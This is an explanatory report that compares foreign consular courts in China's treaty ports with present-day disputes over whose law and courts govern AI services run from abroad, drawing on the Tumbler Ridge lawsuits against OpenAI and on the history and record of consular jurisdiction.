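# Consular Courts in China's Treaty Ports as a Precedent for Deciding Whose Law Governs AI Services Run from Abroad

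## What is being compared with what?

Consular jurisdiction is a state's power to have its consuls or judges try its nationals in another country under its own law. Britain, the United States, France and other powers exercised it in China between 1843 and 1943, chiefly in the treaty ports. These were cities, such as Shanghai, that China opened by treaty to foreign trade and residence from 1842. Consular jurisdiction determined whose law and whose courts applied when a business from one country dealt with people in another. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) services, which companies run in one country for users in dozens of others, and no general treaty settles it.

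In 1880, a Chinese creditor in Shanghai whose debtor was a British merchant had to sue before a British judge, who would apply British law, even though the debt, the goods and both men were in China. Britain and China had recorded this principle in the Chefoo Convention of 1876, which the *Directory and Chronicle 1887* reprints. Disputes between British and Chinese parties went to "the official of the defendant's nationality", who applied the law of his own country. When the defendant was British, a Chinese official could watch the proceedings and protest in detail, but could not decide anything.

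The modern case is messier. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, the Californian company that makes ChatGPT, had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the shooter had opened another. The family of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March, as Fortune (2026) reported. They soon withdrew the claim and sued again with other families in a federal court in California.

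The reason was the law on damages. Mach (2026), in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, set out the differences with the families' lawyer, John Rice. In British Columbia the parents of a dead child can recover almost nothing, because the statute mainly replaces lost financial support. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$475,000 in today's money, and the largest punitive award in a Canadian civil case is C$1.5 million. California generally has no cap on pain and suffering outside medical malpractice, and American punitive awards have run into the billions. Rice has an obvious interest in the contrast, but the caps come from published rulings.

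OpenAI wants the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting heard in Canada instead of California. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company's motions rank British Columbia's interest in the tragedy far above "California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state". The province evidently disagrees, since its government has also sued in California, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December the California judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs. OpenAI had argued that British Columbia's privacy law weighed against release, but the judge gave the argument no weight, noting that nobody from the province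 had asserted a privacy interest.

The Tumbler Ridge families have chosen to sue in the defendant's home court, as the Shanghai creditor had to. OpenAI has argued the opposite in another case. When Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copyright infringement, it asked for an American court and lost that argument on appeal in November, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). A company may fairly take different positions on different facts, but the two cases are a reason not to assume that companies always prefer their own country's law or that the people they harm always prefer theirs.

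### Two meanings of extraterritoriality

Lawyers call both the treaty-port system and the long reach of modern regulation "extraterritorial", and the shared word hides a difference of direction.

In its older sense, extraterritoriality means exemption from the law of the place where one is. *Definition and Early Origins of Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction*, a chapter in a history of the institution, defines consular jurisdiction as the partial or complete exemption of foreigners from local law, combined with the application of their own law by their consuls. The most similar arrangement that survives is diplomatic immunity, but most people covered by consular jurisdiction were private citizens. Consular jurisdiction was also usually one-sided. For example, Americans could claim it in China, but Chinese citizens could not claim it in the United States.

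The second sense is the reach of a state's law beyond its borders. Criddle's study of extraterritoriality in international law, *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), counts a national law as extraterritorial if it regulates what people do outside the state that made it. One of its examples is the European Union's AI Act, which covers providers established outside the Union when people use their systems' output inside it.

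Exemption limits a state's law within its own territory, while reach extends that law beyond it. If Canada exempted American chatbots from Canadian law, a Canadian in Vancouver could not rely on that law against the company running the chatbot. If Canada instead extended its law to chatbots run from abroad, the same person could rely on it against engineers who had never left San Francisco.

Under the treaties, consular jurisdiction both extended British law to Shanghai and took British merchants, as defendants, out of Chinese courts and Chinese law. Criddle's definition covers the treaty ports and the AI Act alike, because it applies whether the foreign law operates beside the local law or excludes it. That is reasonable for a history of states legislating abroad, but for a comparison with AI services the exclusion matters most. When the AI Act applies to an American company, the United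 States remains free to regulate that company under its own law.

### Three states and two rules

Three countries can have a stake in an AI service. The home state is the provider's own country, as Britain was for a British merchant. The user state is where the people who use the service or are harmed by it live. The hosting state is where the computers that run it are located.

In the treaty port, China was both the user state and the hosting state, and the merchant was physically there. With AI, the home state, user state and hosting state can be three different countries. The chatbot DeepSeek has China as its home state, since a company in Hangzhou owns and operates the service under the terms of use of DeepSeek (2026). If a nurse in Toronto asked it a question and a data centre in Singapore computed the answer, Canada would be the user state and Singapore the hosting state, and nobody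 would have crossed a border. This changes what a state would give up by granting a privilege. China gave up the right to judge a merchant when it had him and his stock within physical reach, whereas a user state today may have no one within reach.

"Applying the home state's law" can therefore mean two things, depending on whose home the speaker has in mind.

Under the *home-state rule*, the provider's home law governs its service wherever the users are. Chinese law would govern what DeepSeek does to the nurse in Toronto, and American law what ChatGPT does in Tumbler Ridge. This is the closest counterpart of consular jurisdiction, since a foreign business operates under its own law instead of local law. But the match is imperfect, because in Shanghai British law protected a British merchant only as a defendant. If he sued a Chinese debtor, a Chinese official heard the case under Chinese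 law. A home-state rule that applied no matter who sued would give a provider more protection than the treaties gave the merchant.

Under the *user-state rule*, the law of the users' country governs the service wherever the provider operates it. Canadian law would bind both the company in Hangzhou and the company in San Francisco. This is nearly the reverse of consular jurisdiction, since local law stays in force for local people and the foreign business has to comply with it. The reversal is not exact because the British merchant was in China. Had China kept its jurisdiction over him, it would have been governing its own territory in the ordinary way, whereas Canada would be applying its law outside its borders, to decisions that engineers make in California.

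Some providers already write part of a home-state rule into their contracts. ConductAtlas, a site that collects such clauses, quotes DeepSeek's model licence, which is governed by Chinese law and gives the courts of Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction. It also quotes OpenAI terms that send claims to the courts of San Francisco, except for disputes that another clause covers. But a contract is much weaker than a treaty. It binds only those who accepted it, which would not include a child shot by a ChatGPT user. An agreement between a private company and its customer also cannot remove a state's power to regulate them both.

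### Making law, trying cases and compelling people

This report has so far treated "whose law" and "whose court" as one question, as they were under the Chefoo Convention, where the official who tried a case applied his own country's law. Modern lawyers separate them. An essay on The ALI Adviser explains that the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the field, divides jurisdiction into the power to make law for someone (prescribe), to try them (adjudicate) and to compel them (enforce). A state may have one of these powers without the others.

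The European Union exercises the power to prescribe when it makes rules for an AI provider in California. European courts may still lack the power to try that provider, and European officials may be unable to collect a fine from it.

The Ontario copyright case illustrates the power to adjudicate. Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* reports that OpenAI said it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done its training and web crawling elsewhere. The court of first instance took the case anyway. Sookman (2025), a commentator on Canadian technology law, lists the three links the court relied on: some of the OpenAI companies carried on business in the province, the publishers had a good arguable case of infringement there, and the parties had made relevant contracts there. A good arguable case is a low standard. A court can find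 that it is met, hear the whole dispute, and still conclude that its country's copyright statute does not cover training done abroad. Similarly, a Californian judge may keep the Tumbler Ridge cases but apply British Columbia's law to some of the issues.

Enforcement is the power that states have the least freedom to use abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But the court left states wide discretion, as Criddle recounts, over how far their laws and their courts' jurisdiction extend. OpenAI's motion in California involves a practical consequence of the limit on enforcement. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that the police officers,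 health workers and school officials whose evidence OpenAI wants are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents).

Treaties gave Britain the power to make law for its merchants on Chinese soil, try them in Shanghai and enforce the judgments there. No state that regulates a foreign AI provider has comparable powers by default.

Under international law, a state can prescribe rules only if it has a genuine connection to what it regulates. Criddle sets out the connections that the Restatement accepts. The AI cases in the table are hypothetical.

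| Basis | What the state may regulate | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, property and conduct inside its borders | Singapore sets security rules for a data centre on its soil |
| Effects | Conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its borders | Canada regulates a chatbot run from California whose answers help users in Canada plan violence |
| Nationality | What its own nationals do abroad | China limits what a Hangzhou company may offer to users in Brazil |
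| Harm to nationals | Conduct abroad that harms its nationals | France prosecutes the foreign operator of a voice-cloning service that defrauded a French tourist overseas |
| Protection of the state | Conduct by foreigners abroad against its security or other fundamental interests | Japan prosecutes a foreigner who, from abroad, used an AI agent to break into its defence networks |

(The Restatement adds a short list of universal crimes, such as genocide and piracy, that any state may punish. It has little bearing on ordinary AI services.)

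The home-state rule draws on nationality, and the user-state rule draws mostly on effects. Nationality is the much older principle. Writers from Emer de Vattel in 1758 onwards generally confined a state's law to its territory and its own nationals. The effects principle gained acceptance in American law only in 1945, when a federal appeals court held in the *Alcoa* case that American competition law covered agreements made abroad that were meant to affect American markets and did.

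None of these bases excludes the others. China may regulate DeepSeek because it is a Chinese company, Canada may regulate the same service because of what it does in Canada, and Singapore may regulate the building. Nationality gives the home state a right to regulate its company abroad, but it does not remove the user state's right. In China, a treaty removed that right. A home-state rule for AI would also need the user state to agree to withdraw its own law; otherwise the provider would be subject to both states' laws.

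### What a precedent can do

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison between the consular courts and AI services. Criddle comes closest, tracing a line from the unequal treaties to laws such as the AI Act. Whether the courts are a useful precedent depends on what one wants from them, and people use "precedent" in at least three ways.

A precedent can be binding law, which a court or government has to follow. It is hard to show that the consular courts are a precedent in this sense. The Chefoo Convention was an agreement between Britain and China about their own subjects, and it put no obligation on Canada. To argue that the practice binds other countries, someone would have to show that it had become a general rule. *Lotus* makes that difficult, because if a state needs permission to exercise power on foreign soil, a century of treaties granting permission looks like evidence that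 it was required.

A precedent can also be a tested institutional design, which a government can copy because it worked, even if it has no legal force. The consular courts left a long record, so researchers can check whether creditors got paid and whether powerful people escaped judgment. They then have to check whether the conditions the design relied on, such as a defendant with a known nationality who is physically present in court, exist for an AI service.

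The history can also serve as a warning, which is how Criddle uses it. Criddle argues that peoples have a right to determine the laws that govern them, and that powerful states still override this right when they impose their laws abroad without consent. Much of this criticism is directed at user-state rules, including the European Union's. Yet the home-state rule most resembles the treaty ports, because people would be subject in their own country to the law of a foreign company's home state. Anyone who uses the history as a warning therefore has to decide which of the two rules it is a warning against.

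## How did foreign consuls come to try their own nationals in China?

Consular jurisdiction was already centuries old when Europeans brought it to China. In the Ottoman Empire it rested on the capitulations, grants of privilege that the sultans made to foreign Christian merchants from the sixteenth century onwards. *From Capitulations to Unequal Treaties* (Augusti, 2011) explains that the merchants usually lived in small communities in the ports, where their own consuls, rather than the local courts, judged them. The grants were not reciprocal, because nobody seems to have expected Turkish merchants to settle in Europe and want the same treatment. In 1740 the sultan signed a treaty with France that turned French privileges from a favour into a binding contract. Other European states then gained the same benefits through most-favoured-nation clauses, which give one state every privilege granted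 to any other.

### Canton before 1842

China had no such tradition. Its seaborne trade with the West ran almost entirely through the southern port of Canton, where officials expected foreigners to obey Chinese law and had an effective way of making them. *Foreign Rights and Interests in China* (Willoughby, 1927) describes the system. Every foreigner needed a guarantor from a group of about a dozen licensed Chinese merchants. The guarantor answered to the authorities for the foreigner's payments and conduct, and could be fined or banished. As a last resort, officials stopped the trade, and they could do so for all foreigners over one person's offence.

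Foreign traders complained that Chinese courts used torture, that prisons and punishments were cruel, and that one person could suffer for another's offence. In the best-known clash, in 1821, a Chinese woman died after an earthenware jar from an American ship hit her on the head. The authorities accused an Italian-born sailor named Terranova of dropping it. A Chinese magistrate tried him on board and found him guilty, but the Americans thought the trial unfair and would not hand him over for execution. Officials then halted American trade at the port, cut off the ship's provisions and locked up its Chinese guarantor. The Americans gave Terranova up, and after a second trial on shore, with no foreigner present, the authorities had him strangled. Although the Americans thought Chinese law unjust, they did not claim to be exempt from it. An eyewitness of the first trial recalled them conceding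 that they were "bound to submit to your laws while we are in your waters".

In December 1833 the British king ordered the creation of a criminal and admiralty court to try offences by British subjects in China, according to a later order printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. China did not agree to any such court for another ten years.

The friction became unmanageable once it also involved the opium that traders were importing from India. Britain won the resulting Opium War, and the Treaty of Nanking of 1842 opened five ports to British merchants and allowed British consuls there. The treaty did not expressly let the consuls try anyone, though Willoughby thinks the negotiators understood that the consuls would. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, had listed consular jurisdiction among the demands Britain would make instead if China refused to cede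 an island. The historian Tyler Dennett inferred from this that the Chinese government had preferred losing Hong Kong to granting the jurisdiction, but Britain had obtained both by the end of 1843.

### Did the treaties create the right?

Caleb Cushing, the lawyer who negotiated the first American treaty with China in 1844, maintained that his country had not needed China's permission to try Americans there. In a dispatch that September, he argued that established international law already exempted them from Chinese law. He wrote that China neither understood nor respected the law of nations. In his account, it had ignored flags of truce, detained a British diplomatic agent and treated European envoys as bearers of tribute, so it could not claim a state's normal authority over foreigners on its soil. Cushing pointed to the Ottoman Empire, and to an older Europe in which law had followed the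 person instead of the territory. Yet he also granted that China had as good a claim to be called civilised as most Christian states, which makes it hard to see why it should have had less authority at home than they did.

Wellington Koo, a Chinese diplomat and scholar, rejected this view in 1912, arguing that the right came from the treaties alone. Britain had begun exercising jurisdiction without China's consent, and the war had then forced China to recognise it.

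Willoughby agrees with Koo. Ottoman rulers were content to let non-Muslims live under their own law, and this became the custom, whereas China had always insisted on its own jurisdiction, even when it could not enforce it. Willoughby had been a legal adviser to the Chinese Republic, so he was not a neutral judge. But the American writer F. E. Hinckley had reached the same view in 1906, after finding that the treaties with Turkey referred to privileges based on custom and those with China did not. The Terranova case also weakens Cushing's argument, since American traders in 1821 plainly knew of no exemption.

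Under Cushing's theory, a state may declare its nationals exempt from the law of a country it considers legally backward, while under Koo's the exemption extends only as far as the host country has agreed. Koo's view fits the earlier point that a home-state rule for AI would need the user state's agreement.

### What each treaty added

Britain and China wrote the arrangement down in 1843, in Article XIII of their general trade regulations. For crimes, Britain would make laws for British offenders and its consul would enforce them, while Chinese offenders would face Chinese law. In other disputes, anyone with a grievance, British or Chinese, took it to the British consul, who tried to arrange a friendly settlement. If he failed, he asked for a Chinese officer, and the two examined the matter together and decided it "equitably". The article did not specify whose law they should apply. A British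 order of 17 April 1844, recited in The Gazette, then gave each consul in China authority over the British subjects in his district.

The American treaty of 1844 was more thorough. Under Article XXI, only American officials could try an American for a crime in China, under American law. Under Article XXIV, officials of the two countries would still jointly decide disputes between Americans and Chinese. Article XXV excluded China from disputes that involved no Chinese person. American authorities would settle disputes between Americans, and disputes between Americans and other foreigners would follow whatever their two governments had agreed, "without interference on the part of China". The treaty also ruled out the Canton system of guarantors. Under Article XVI, neither government would answer for its people's debts, so a creditor had to pursue the debtor himself, with the consul's help.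 France obtained substantially the same rights in 1844, and Norway and Sweden did in 1847.

The treaties Britain, the United States and France each signed at Tientsin in 1858 extended the system inland and set rules for arrest. Chinese officials who caught a British traveller in the interior without a passport, or committing an offence, had to hand him to the nearest consul and could use no more force than was needed to hold him. The American treaty let the authorities of either country arrest an American for trial. It also added insults against Chinese people and any other "improper act" in China to the crimes that American officials alone could punish. Officials of both countries were still supposed to decide jointly any dispute over money or property between a foreigner and a Chinese person.

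Britain and China gave that up at Chefoo in 1876. For mixed cases (those between British and Chinese parties), they adopted the rule that the Shanghai creditor faced in 1880. The clause in *The Chefoo Convention, 1876* began by saying that the rule held "so long as the laws of the two countries differ from each other", a condition that later mattered a good deal. Under that wording, the arrangement was a response to a legal difference and might lapse if the difference disappeared.

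The American treaty of 1880 adopted the same rule in its Article IV and also let the watching official present, examine and cross-examine witnesses. Even so, one of the State Department's correspondents later argued that the treaty had demoted him, because under the treaties of 1844 and 1858 the officers of both nations had decided such disputes together. The treaty texts support this for civil disputes, but in criminal cases the defendant's own authorities had always decided alone.

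### How the privilege spread

Most-favoured-nation clauses let one power claim the better terms that another had extracted from China, as they had in the Ottoman Empire. Britain had such a clause in its supplementary treaty of 1843, so it could rely on the fuller American terms of 1844 without negotiating them again. China therefore could not easily withdraw a concession from any one power. By the time Willoughby wrote, fifteen states held the privilege of trying their own nationals, including Peru, Denmark and Switzerland, which was the last to get it, in 1918.

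Lawyers disagreed about whether such a clause alone was enough. Chile's 1915 treaty contained one but did not mention jurisdiction. When Chile's honorary consul in Shanghai tried to take the case of a Chinese man who claimed Chilean citizenship, China refused, and the other foreign diplomats did not support the consul. But Bolivia, whose 1919 treaty had the same kind of clause, had to waive consular jurisdiction in a separate exchange of notes. The waiver would have been pointless if the clause could not confer jurisdiction. Professor Quigley, whom Willoughby quotes, thought the Bolivian episode was the better evidence.

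Arrangements varied among the fifteen states. Brazil, Mexico and Japan had agreed with China that neither side would send an official when its nationals sued in the other's courts. Britain and the United States had the right to send an observer. Most of the others still used the formula of 1844, so a consul and a Chinese official might jointly settle a dispute between a Danish merchant and his Chinese customer, acting more as mediators than as judges.

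### The defendant rule in four disputes

Under the defendant rule, a court of the defendant's nationality heard the case and applied its own country's law. In cases between Chinese and British or American parties, an official of the plaintiff's nationality could attend the proceedings and protest against them in detail. For example, if a British merchant in Shanghai in 1885 had not paid a Chinese seller for a cargo of cotton, a British court would have heard the seller's claim under English law, and a Chinese official could have attended.

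| Who sues whom | Who decides | Law | Official on the plaintiff's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briton sues Briton | British judge | English | None |
| Chinese sues Briton | British judge | English | A Chinese official may watch and protest |
| Briton sues Chinese | Chinese magistrate, sitting in Shanghai's Mixed Court | Chinese | A British official may watch and protest |
| American sues Briton | British judge | English | None under the treaties with China |

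China has no part in the American's claim or in the quarrel between the two Britons, even if both Britons have lived in Shanghai for twenty years and the cotton is in a warehouse there. According to Koo, when foreigners of different nationalities had a dispute, their consuls usually tried to arrange a settlement, and if that failed the plaintiff sued in the defendant's consular court. A foreigner whose country lacked the privilege of trying its own nationals, such as a Nicaraguan, answered to the Chinese magistrate, as a Chinese defendant did.

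Foreigners benefited more than Chinese litigants from the right to protest. If a British observer thought a Chinese magistrate's decision was flagrantly unjust and the magistrate would not change it, the case could go to the British legation in Peking, which could raise it with the Chinese government. China had the same right to send observers to British and American courts, but Quigley reported in 1926 that China had not used it, so a Chinese creditor before a British judge could not expect a Chinese official to attend.

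Counterclaims show how strictly the rule divided people by nationality. Suppose a Chinese cotton dealer sued a British merchant for 1,000 taels (a tael was a weight of silver used as money), and the merchant admitted the debt but said the dealer owed him 1,200 for an earlier cargo that had arrived rotten. A court in England would have heard both claims and ordered the dealer to pay the difference of 200. The British court in Shanghai could not do this because the merchant's claim was against a Chinese person, so only a Chinese court could hear it, under Chinese law. A. M. Latter, a British barrister in Shanghai, complained in 1903 that this held "however obvious the validity of the counterclaim may be". The merchant had to pay the 1,000 taels and then start a new case before a Chinese magistrate, who might judge his claim differently. Similarly, a creditor who wanted to sue a Briton, an American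 and a Frenchman over the same transaction had to go to three courts.

Chinese law could also determine what a foreign defendant was allowed to do. In 1878 the Chinese foreign office told its ministers abroad that foreigners still had to obey Chinese law, and that the treaties had only changed who punished them. If Chinese law closed a passage to the public, a foreigner could not use it either, and if he did, his own officials should punish him under whichever of their laws came closest. George Seward, the American minister in Peking, accepted part of this. He wrote that throwing ballast into a river was no crime in itself, but that if China prohibited it, the United States was obliged to provide some remedy against Americans who did it. He did not accept that Chinese law bound Americans as it bound Chinese subjects, and he would not have American courts punish a father for his son's offences,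 as Chinese law allowed.

Land was an exception. In 1904 a British judge held that Chinese law governed land that British subjects owned in Tientsin. English courts normally apply the law of the place where land lies, and he saw a practical reason to do so here. British plots often bordered French and German ones, and if each owner's national law governed his plot, rights over a boundary would change whenever a plot was sold to someone of another nationality. The judge concluded that Chinese land law consisted almost entirely of local custom, and that English forms of conveyance had become part of it after British residents had used them for fifty years.

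### The courts and their appeals

In the early years consuls tried cases themselves, and appeals from British consuls went to Hong Kong. This became inconvenient as trade moved north towards the Yangtze, and in 1865 Britain opened a Supreme Court in Shanghai, which at first served both China and Japan. It sat until the Japanese navy occupied its premises in December 1941, and Britain gave up its jurisdiction by treaty in 1943.

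By the 1920s Britain had a complete legal system in China. The Supreme Court's judges were lawyers with at least seven years at the bar. They heard all British cases in the Shanghai district and every British murder trial and divorce in the country. Elsewhere consuls still presided over local courts, where they could hear civil claims of any size but could impose no more than a year in prison and a £100 fine in criminal cases. A losing party could appeal to a bench of three judges in Shanghai and, if the case involved £500 or more, to the Privy Council in London. The British minister in Peking had to confirm any death sentence before it could be carried out.

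The American system relied on amateurs for longer. Under statutes Congress passed from 1848 onwards, a consul with no legal training could try his fellow citizens. For a serious charge he had to summon up to four American residents, chosen by lot from an approved list, and a capital charge required four. If any of them disagreed with him, the case went to the American minister in Peking. Appeals in large civil cases went to a federal court in California.

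Congress created the United States Court for China in 1906 to deal with the faults of this arrangement, including untrained judges and doctrines that varied from consul to consul. It had one judge, a professional lawyer appointed for ten years, who sat in Shanghai and visited Canton, Tientsin and Hankow at least once a year. Consuls still tried petty crimes and civil claims of up to $500. Appeals went to the federal appeals court in San Francisco and from there, in some cases, to the US Supreme Court. The court closed permanently in 1943.

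The new judge had to work out which American law applied in Shanghai, because the individual states make most American law on crime, property and marriage, and a merchant in China did not live in any of them. In 1907 the San Francisco court ruled, in the case of a man named Biddle, that the judge could apply the criminal codes Congress had enacted for Alaska and the District of Columbia. Later judges also used Congress's laws for those two places in divorce and company cases. An American defendant in Shanghai was not subject to Chinese law, but he also lacked some of the constitutional protections he would have had at home. In 1891 the US Supreme Court had upheld the conviction of a sailor, Ross, whom a consular court in Japan had tried for murder without a jury. The Court reasoned that the Constitution had no force in another country.

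Much of the work was mundane. American courts in China, which served a population of about 12,000, tried 1,006 cases from 1923 to 1925. All but 61 were tried in Shanghai, and about 400 were breaches of the city's municipal by-laws. France and Italy had by then appointed some special judges to help their consuls, Norway had one trained consular judge in Shanghai, and Japan sent trained officials to three cities. Other powers relied on ordinary consuls.

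### Arrest, prison and removal

A Chinese policeman could arrest a British or American thief, but had to take him at once to the consul of the thief's own country. Foreign powers ran their own police in their settlements in the treaty ports. Under the American statute, a consul could also issue a warrant based on facts "within his own knowledge" and then try the person he had accused.

A British order published in The Gazette allowed consuls to make rules for the "peace, order, and good government" of British subjects in China, and to punish breaches with fines or imprisonment. The same consul could therefore make a rule, try a merchant for breaking it and imprison him.

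Punishment often meant leaving China. Americans with short sentences usually served them in the American jail in Shanghai. Those with more than three months to serve went by ship to Bilibid prison in Manila, which the United States then governed, or to the United States.

Returning fugitives for trial was harder. China had no extradition treaties, and Hinckley complained in 1912 that the United States could not extradite an American offender between its own territory and China, although it had full power over him in both. Britain could return its fugitives from any British territory. Willoughby was less sure about the American rule, and mentioned newspaper reports of an attempt to bring a former clerk of the United States Court for China back from America on a charge of embezzling the court's money.

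### Confinement to the ports

In return for giving up the power to try foreign merchants, China could keep track of them and keep them away from most of its population. The supplementary treaty of 1843 confined them and their trade to the five open ports: Canton, Amoy, Foochow, Ningpo and Shanghai. They could go only a short distance into the surrounding country, within limits that local officials set together with the British consul.

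China gradually opened more ports, and after 1858 foreigners could travel inland with a passport. Missionaries settled in the interior and remained under consular jurisdiction there. But China still kept ordinary foreign business out of most of the country, and its representatives openly gave consular jurisdiction as the reason. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, Wang Chung-hui, a Chinese delegate, said it would be inexpedient to open all of China to foreign trade until the powers gave the system up or changed it substantially. Willoughby thought the immunity put foreign companies at a serious disadvantage. They had their own judges in Shanghai and Tientsin, but could not trade on normal terms with the hundreds of millions of customers beyond the ports.

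Probably no one in the 1840s foresaw how many people the privilege would cover. In 1925, the Chinese customs service counted 254,006 foreigners and 6,473 foreign firms with extraterritorial status, and another 83,235 foreigners and 1,270 firms without it. The percentages published with the count imply that about 218,000 of the foreigners with this status were Japanese, most of them in Manchuria. Japan had no treaty with China when Cushing and the British negotiators drafted the early treaties.

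Some Western writers argued that China had not understood what it was signing. Robert Hart, the Irishman who ran the customs service for decades, said it had never occurred to the Chinese that they were giving up jurisdiction over foreigners. Willoughby was only partly convinced. Chinese officials had stopped a whole nation's trade to get hold of one sailor, so they knew this jurisdiction was important, and they gave it up only under pressure. He thought they probably cared little about quarrels among the foreigners themselves, since they preferred their own people to settle disputes out of court too. But they had not foreseen how many people the concession would cover. It grew from a few merchants in five ports to a quarter of a million people, and the treaties had set no limit on the number.

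## How well did the consular courts work, and why were they abolished?

Foreign merchants in China defended the consular courts because they wanted to trade under a law they knew and distrusted Chinese justice, especially in criminal cases. In a 1903 article that Willoughby quotes, Latter, the Shanghai barrister who complained about counterclaims, described what foreigners disliked about Chinese courts. A magistrate hearing a commercial dispute had no code to apply and did not have to follow earlier decisions, so he might decide the same question differently from one day to the next. Chinese law dealt mainly in punishments, and the loser of an ordinary commercial case was usually punished. Latter knew of one court that told the parties their case was difficult and they should settle it themselves. As a British barrister, Latter had professional reasons to prefer British courts, and by 1927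 Willoughby thought his description was out of date, because China had trained judges and drafted modern codes.

In 1876, Robert Hart of the customs service listed both sides' complaints about criminal trials. Foreigners repeated their old complaint about torture, and said that Chinese officials took bribes and let real attackers go while punishing some friendless substitute. Chinese people said that foreign courts reduced murder to manslaughter and gave a short prison term where Chinese law required death. They also noticed that foreigners demanded an execution when a foreigner died but offered a small sum of money when a Chinese person did. Foreign courts made the accuser prove the charge, while Chinese courts required a confession to convict. Hart thought that the two sides largely agreed about what was a crime, and that most of the resentment came from the lack of a common procedure.

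The most serious charge against the consular courts was that the judge was also the defendant's protector, because a consul's first duty was to look after his country's subjects. Latter thought that consuls far too often found for the defendant as a matter of course, and Willoughby agreed that at least some of the courts were biased.

The courts also had little power over anyone except the defendant. A British judge could not punish a Chinese plaintiff for lying under oath, and a French witness could refuse to answer an American judge's questions. In Shanghai the foreign courts partly fixed this by agreeing that each would punish its own nationals for perjury or contempt in another's court. Some governments had never specified which of their laws applied in China, so their consuls sometimes had no law they could use to try an offender.

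Chinese police had trouble even with Chinese suspects who were on foreign premises. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, China unsuccessfully asked for its courts' warrants to take effect in foreign concessions and foreign-owned buildings without a consul examining them first.

Distance was another complaint. The historian Hsia Ching-lin wrote that the nearest consulate might be up to 500 miles from where a foreigner had wronged someone. Few Chinese people knew what the treaties said, and there were no lawyers to explain them, so the victim would usually "swallow his grievance". A correspondent of Willoughby's with long experience of China thought this exaggerated. He wrote that most foreigners outside the ports were law-abiding missionaries, and that reaching a consular court was little harder than reaching a county court in Maryland. Appeals were a clearer problem, because many consular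 decisions allowed none, and where an appeal was possible the cost usually deterred Chinese plaintiffs.

The consuls' lack of legal training probably mattered less than it seems. As Willoughby points out, most of their cases concerned drunkenness, minor assaults and unpaid tradesmen's bills.

### The evidence on bias

The best evidence on bias comes from Japan, where Western consuls held similar courts until 1899. The accusation of bias there goes back to Baba Tatsui, who had been studying law in London. In an 1876 booklet, he wrote that British consuls had an interest in protecting their countrymen and that most English residents were prejudiced against the Japanese. Later Japanese writers relied heavily on the booklet, according to the historian Richard Chang in *The Chishima Case* (1975).

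Chang spent ten years checking whether the accusation was true. According to Gray's (1985) *Review of The Justice of the Western Consular Courts*, Chang first tried to count the cases in which a Japanese person sued a foreigner or was the complainant in a prosecution. He estimated that British and American courts heard about 2,800 of them between 1859 and 1899, and other Western courts about 700. Writers who called the courts unjust had often relied on just five notorious cases, all from British courts.

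Chang concluded that the courts were more impartial than their critics claimed, and that by the British legal standards of the time they did not systematically discriminate against the Japanese. This summary of his view comes from *Selbstregulierung einer Fremdenkolonie* (Fuess 2013), a study of German consular courts in Japan and Korea. The qualification about British standards is important because a judge could apply English law correctly to a Japanese plaintiff who had no reason to know its rules of evidence, and the result would be fair by Chang's standard.

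Other historians have partly supported Chang. Christopher Roberts studied a large number of British cases in Japan. According to a Japan Society review, *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859-1899*, he found that the assessors, local residents who served as a kind of jury, sometimes favoured British parties, but that the courts worked hard to be fair. Hoare, in *Richard T. Chang. The Justice of the Western Consular Courts*, called Chang's book "good in parts only". He agreed that the traditional account was bad history, but found that Chang had made mistakes about when and where France opened its consulates, and suspected that Chang did not know his material well. Those mistakes do not concern the verdicts, but they are a reason for caution about Chang's counts.

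The counts do look low. Fuess reprints Japanese justice ministry figures for complaints that Japanese people brought against foreigners from 1878 to 1898. The ministry counted 2,033 against Britons and 951 against Americans, already more than Chang's estimate for the whole forty years. For the other Western nationalities it counted 1,529, about twice Chang's total. The ministry may have included complaints that never came to trial. If so, hundreds of people dropped or settled their claims, and a study of verdicts cannot show whether they did so because they had been paid or because they expected to lose.

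Japanese plaintiffs were also rare, even though the courts sat in Japan. They brought 16 of the 98 civil cases in the German courts in 1876 and 1877. Fuess suggests that foreigners may have done more business with one another, and that the Japanese may have doubted they would get justice. A court could treat every plaintiff equally and still fail people who never brought a case. The courts' main users were foreigners with claims against other foreigners.

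Fuess describes six claims that Japanese plaintiffs brought in the German courts between 1874 and 1877. Two succeeded, including a merchant's claim for 1,000 yen under a written contract, and the courts dismissed two for lack of proof. The parties settled one, and the court put the last on hold until a Japanese court had decided a related dispute. Six cases are far too few to measure bias, and Fuess does not reach a firm conclusion about it, but he notes that the German judges apparently worked mostly in German and that the court in Kobe once refused to let a Japanese lawyer represent a Japanese plaintiff.

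A criminal case from 1880 shows how the system could produce an unjust result even with an unbiased judge. Joseph Heid, an innkeeper in Yokohama, persuaded a newspaper boy named Ozawa to steal a copy of the *Japan Gazette* for him every day. Heid paid one yen a month instead of the normal 2.5. The German consul did not believe Heid's excuses and jailed him for seven days for buying stolen goods. A Japanese court sentenced Ozawa to a year in prison because Japanese law punished theft from an employer harshly. Each court applied its own law, and the man who proposed the theft received a much lighter sentence than the boy.

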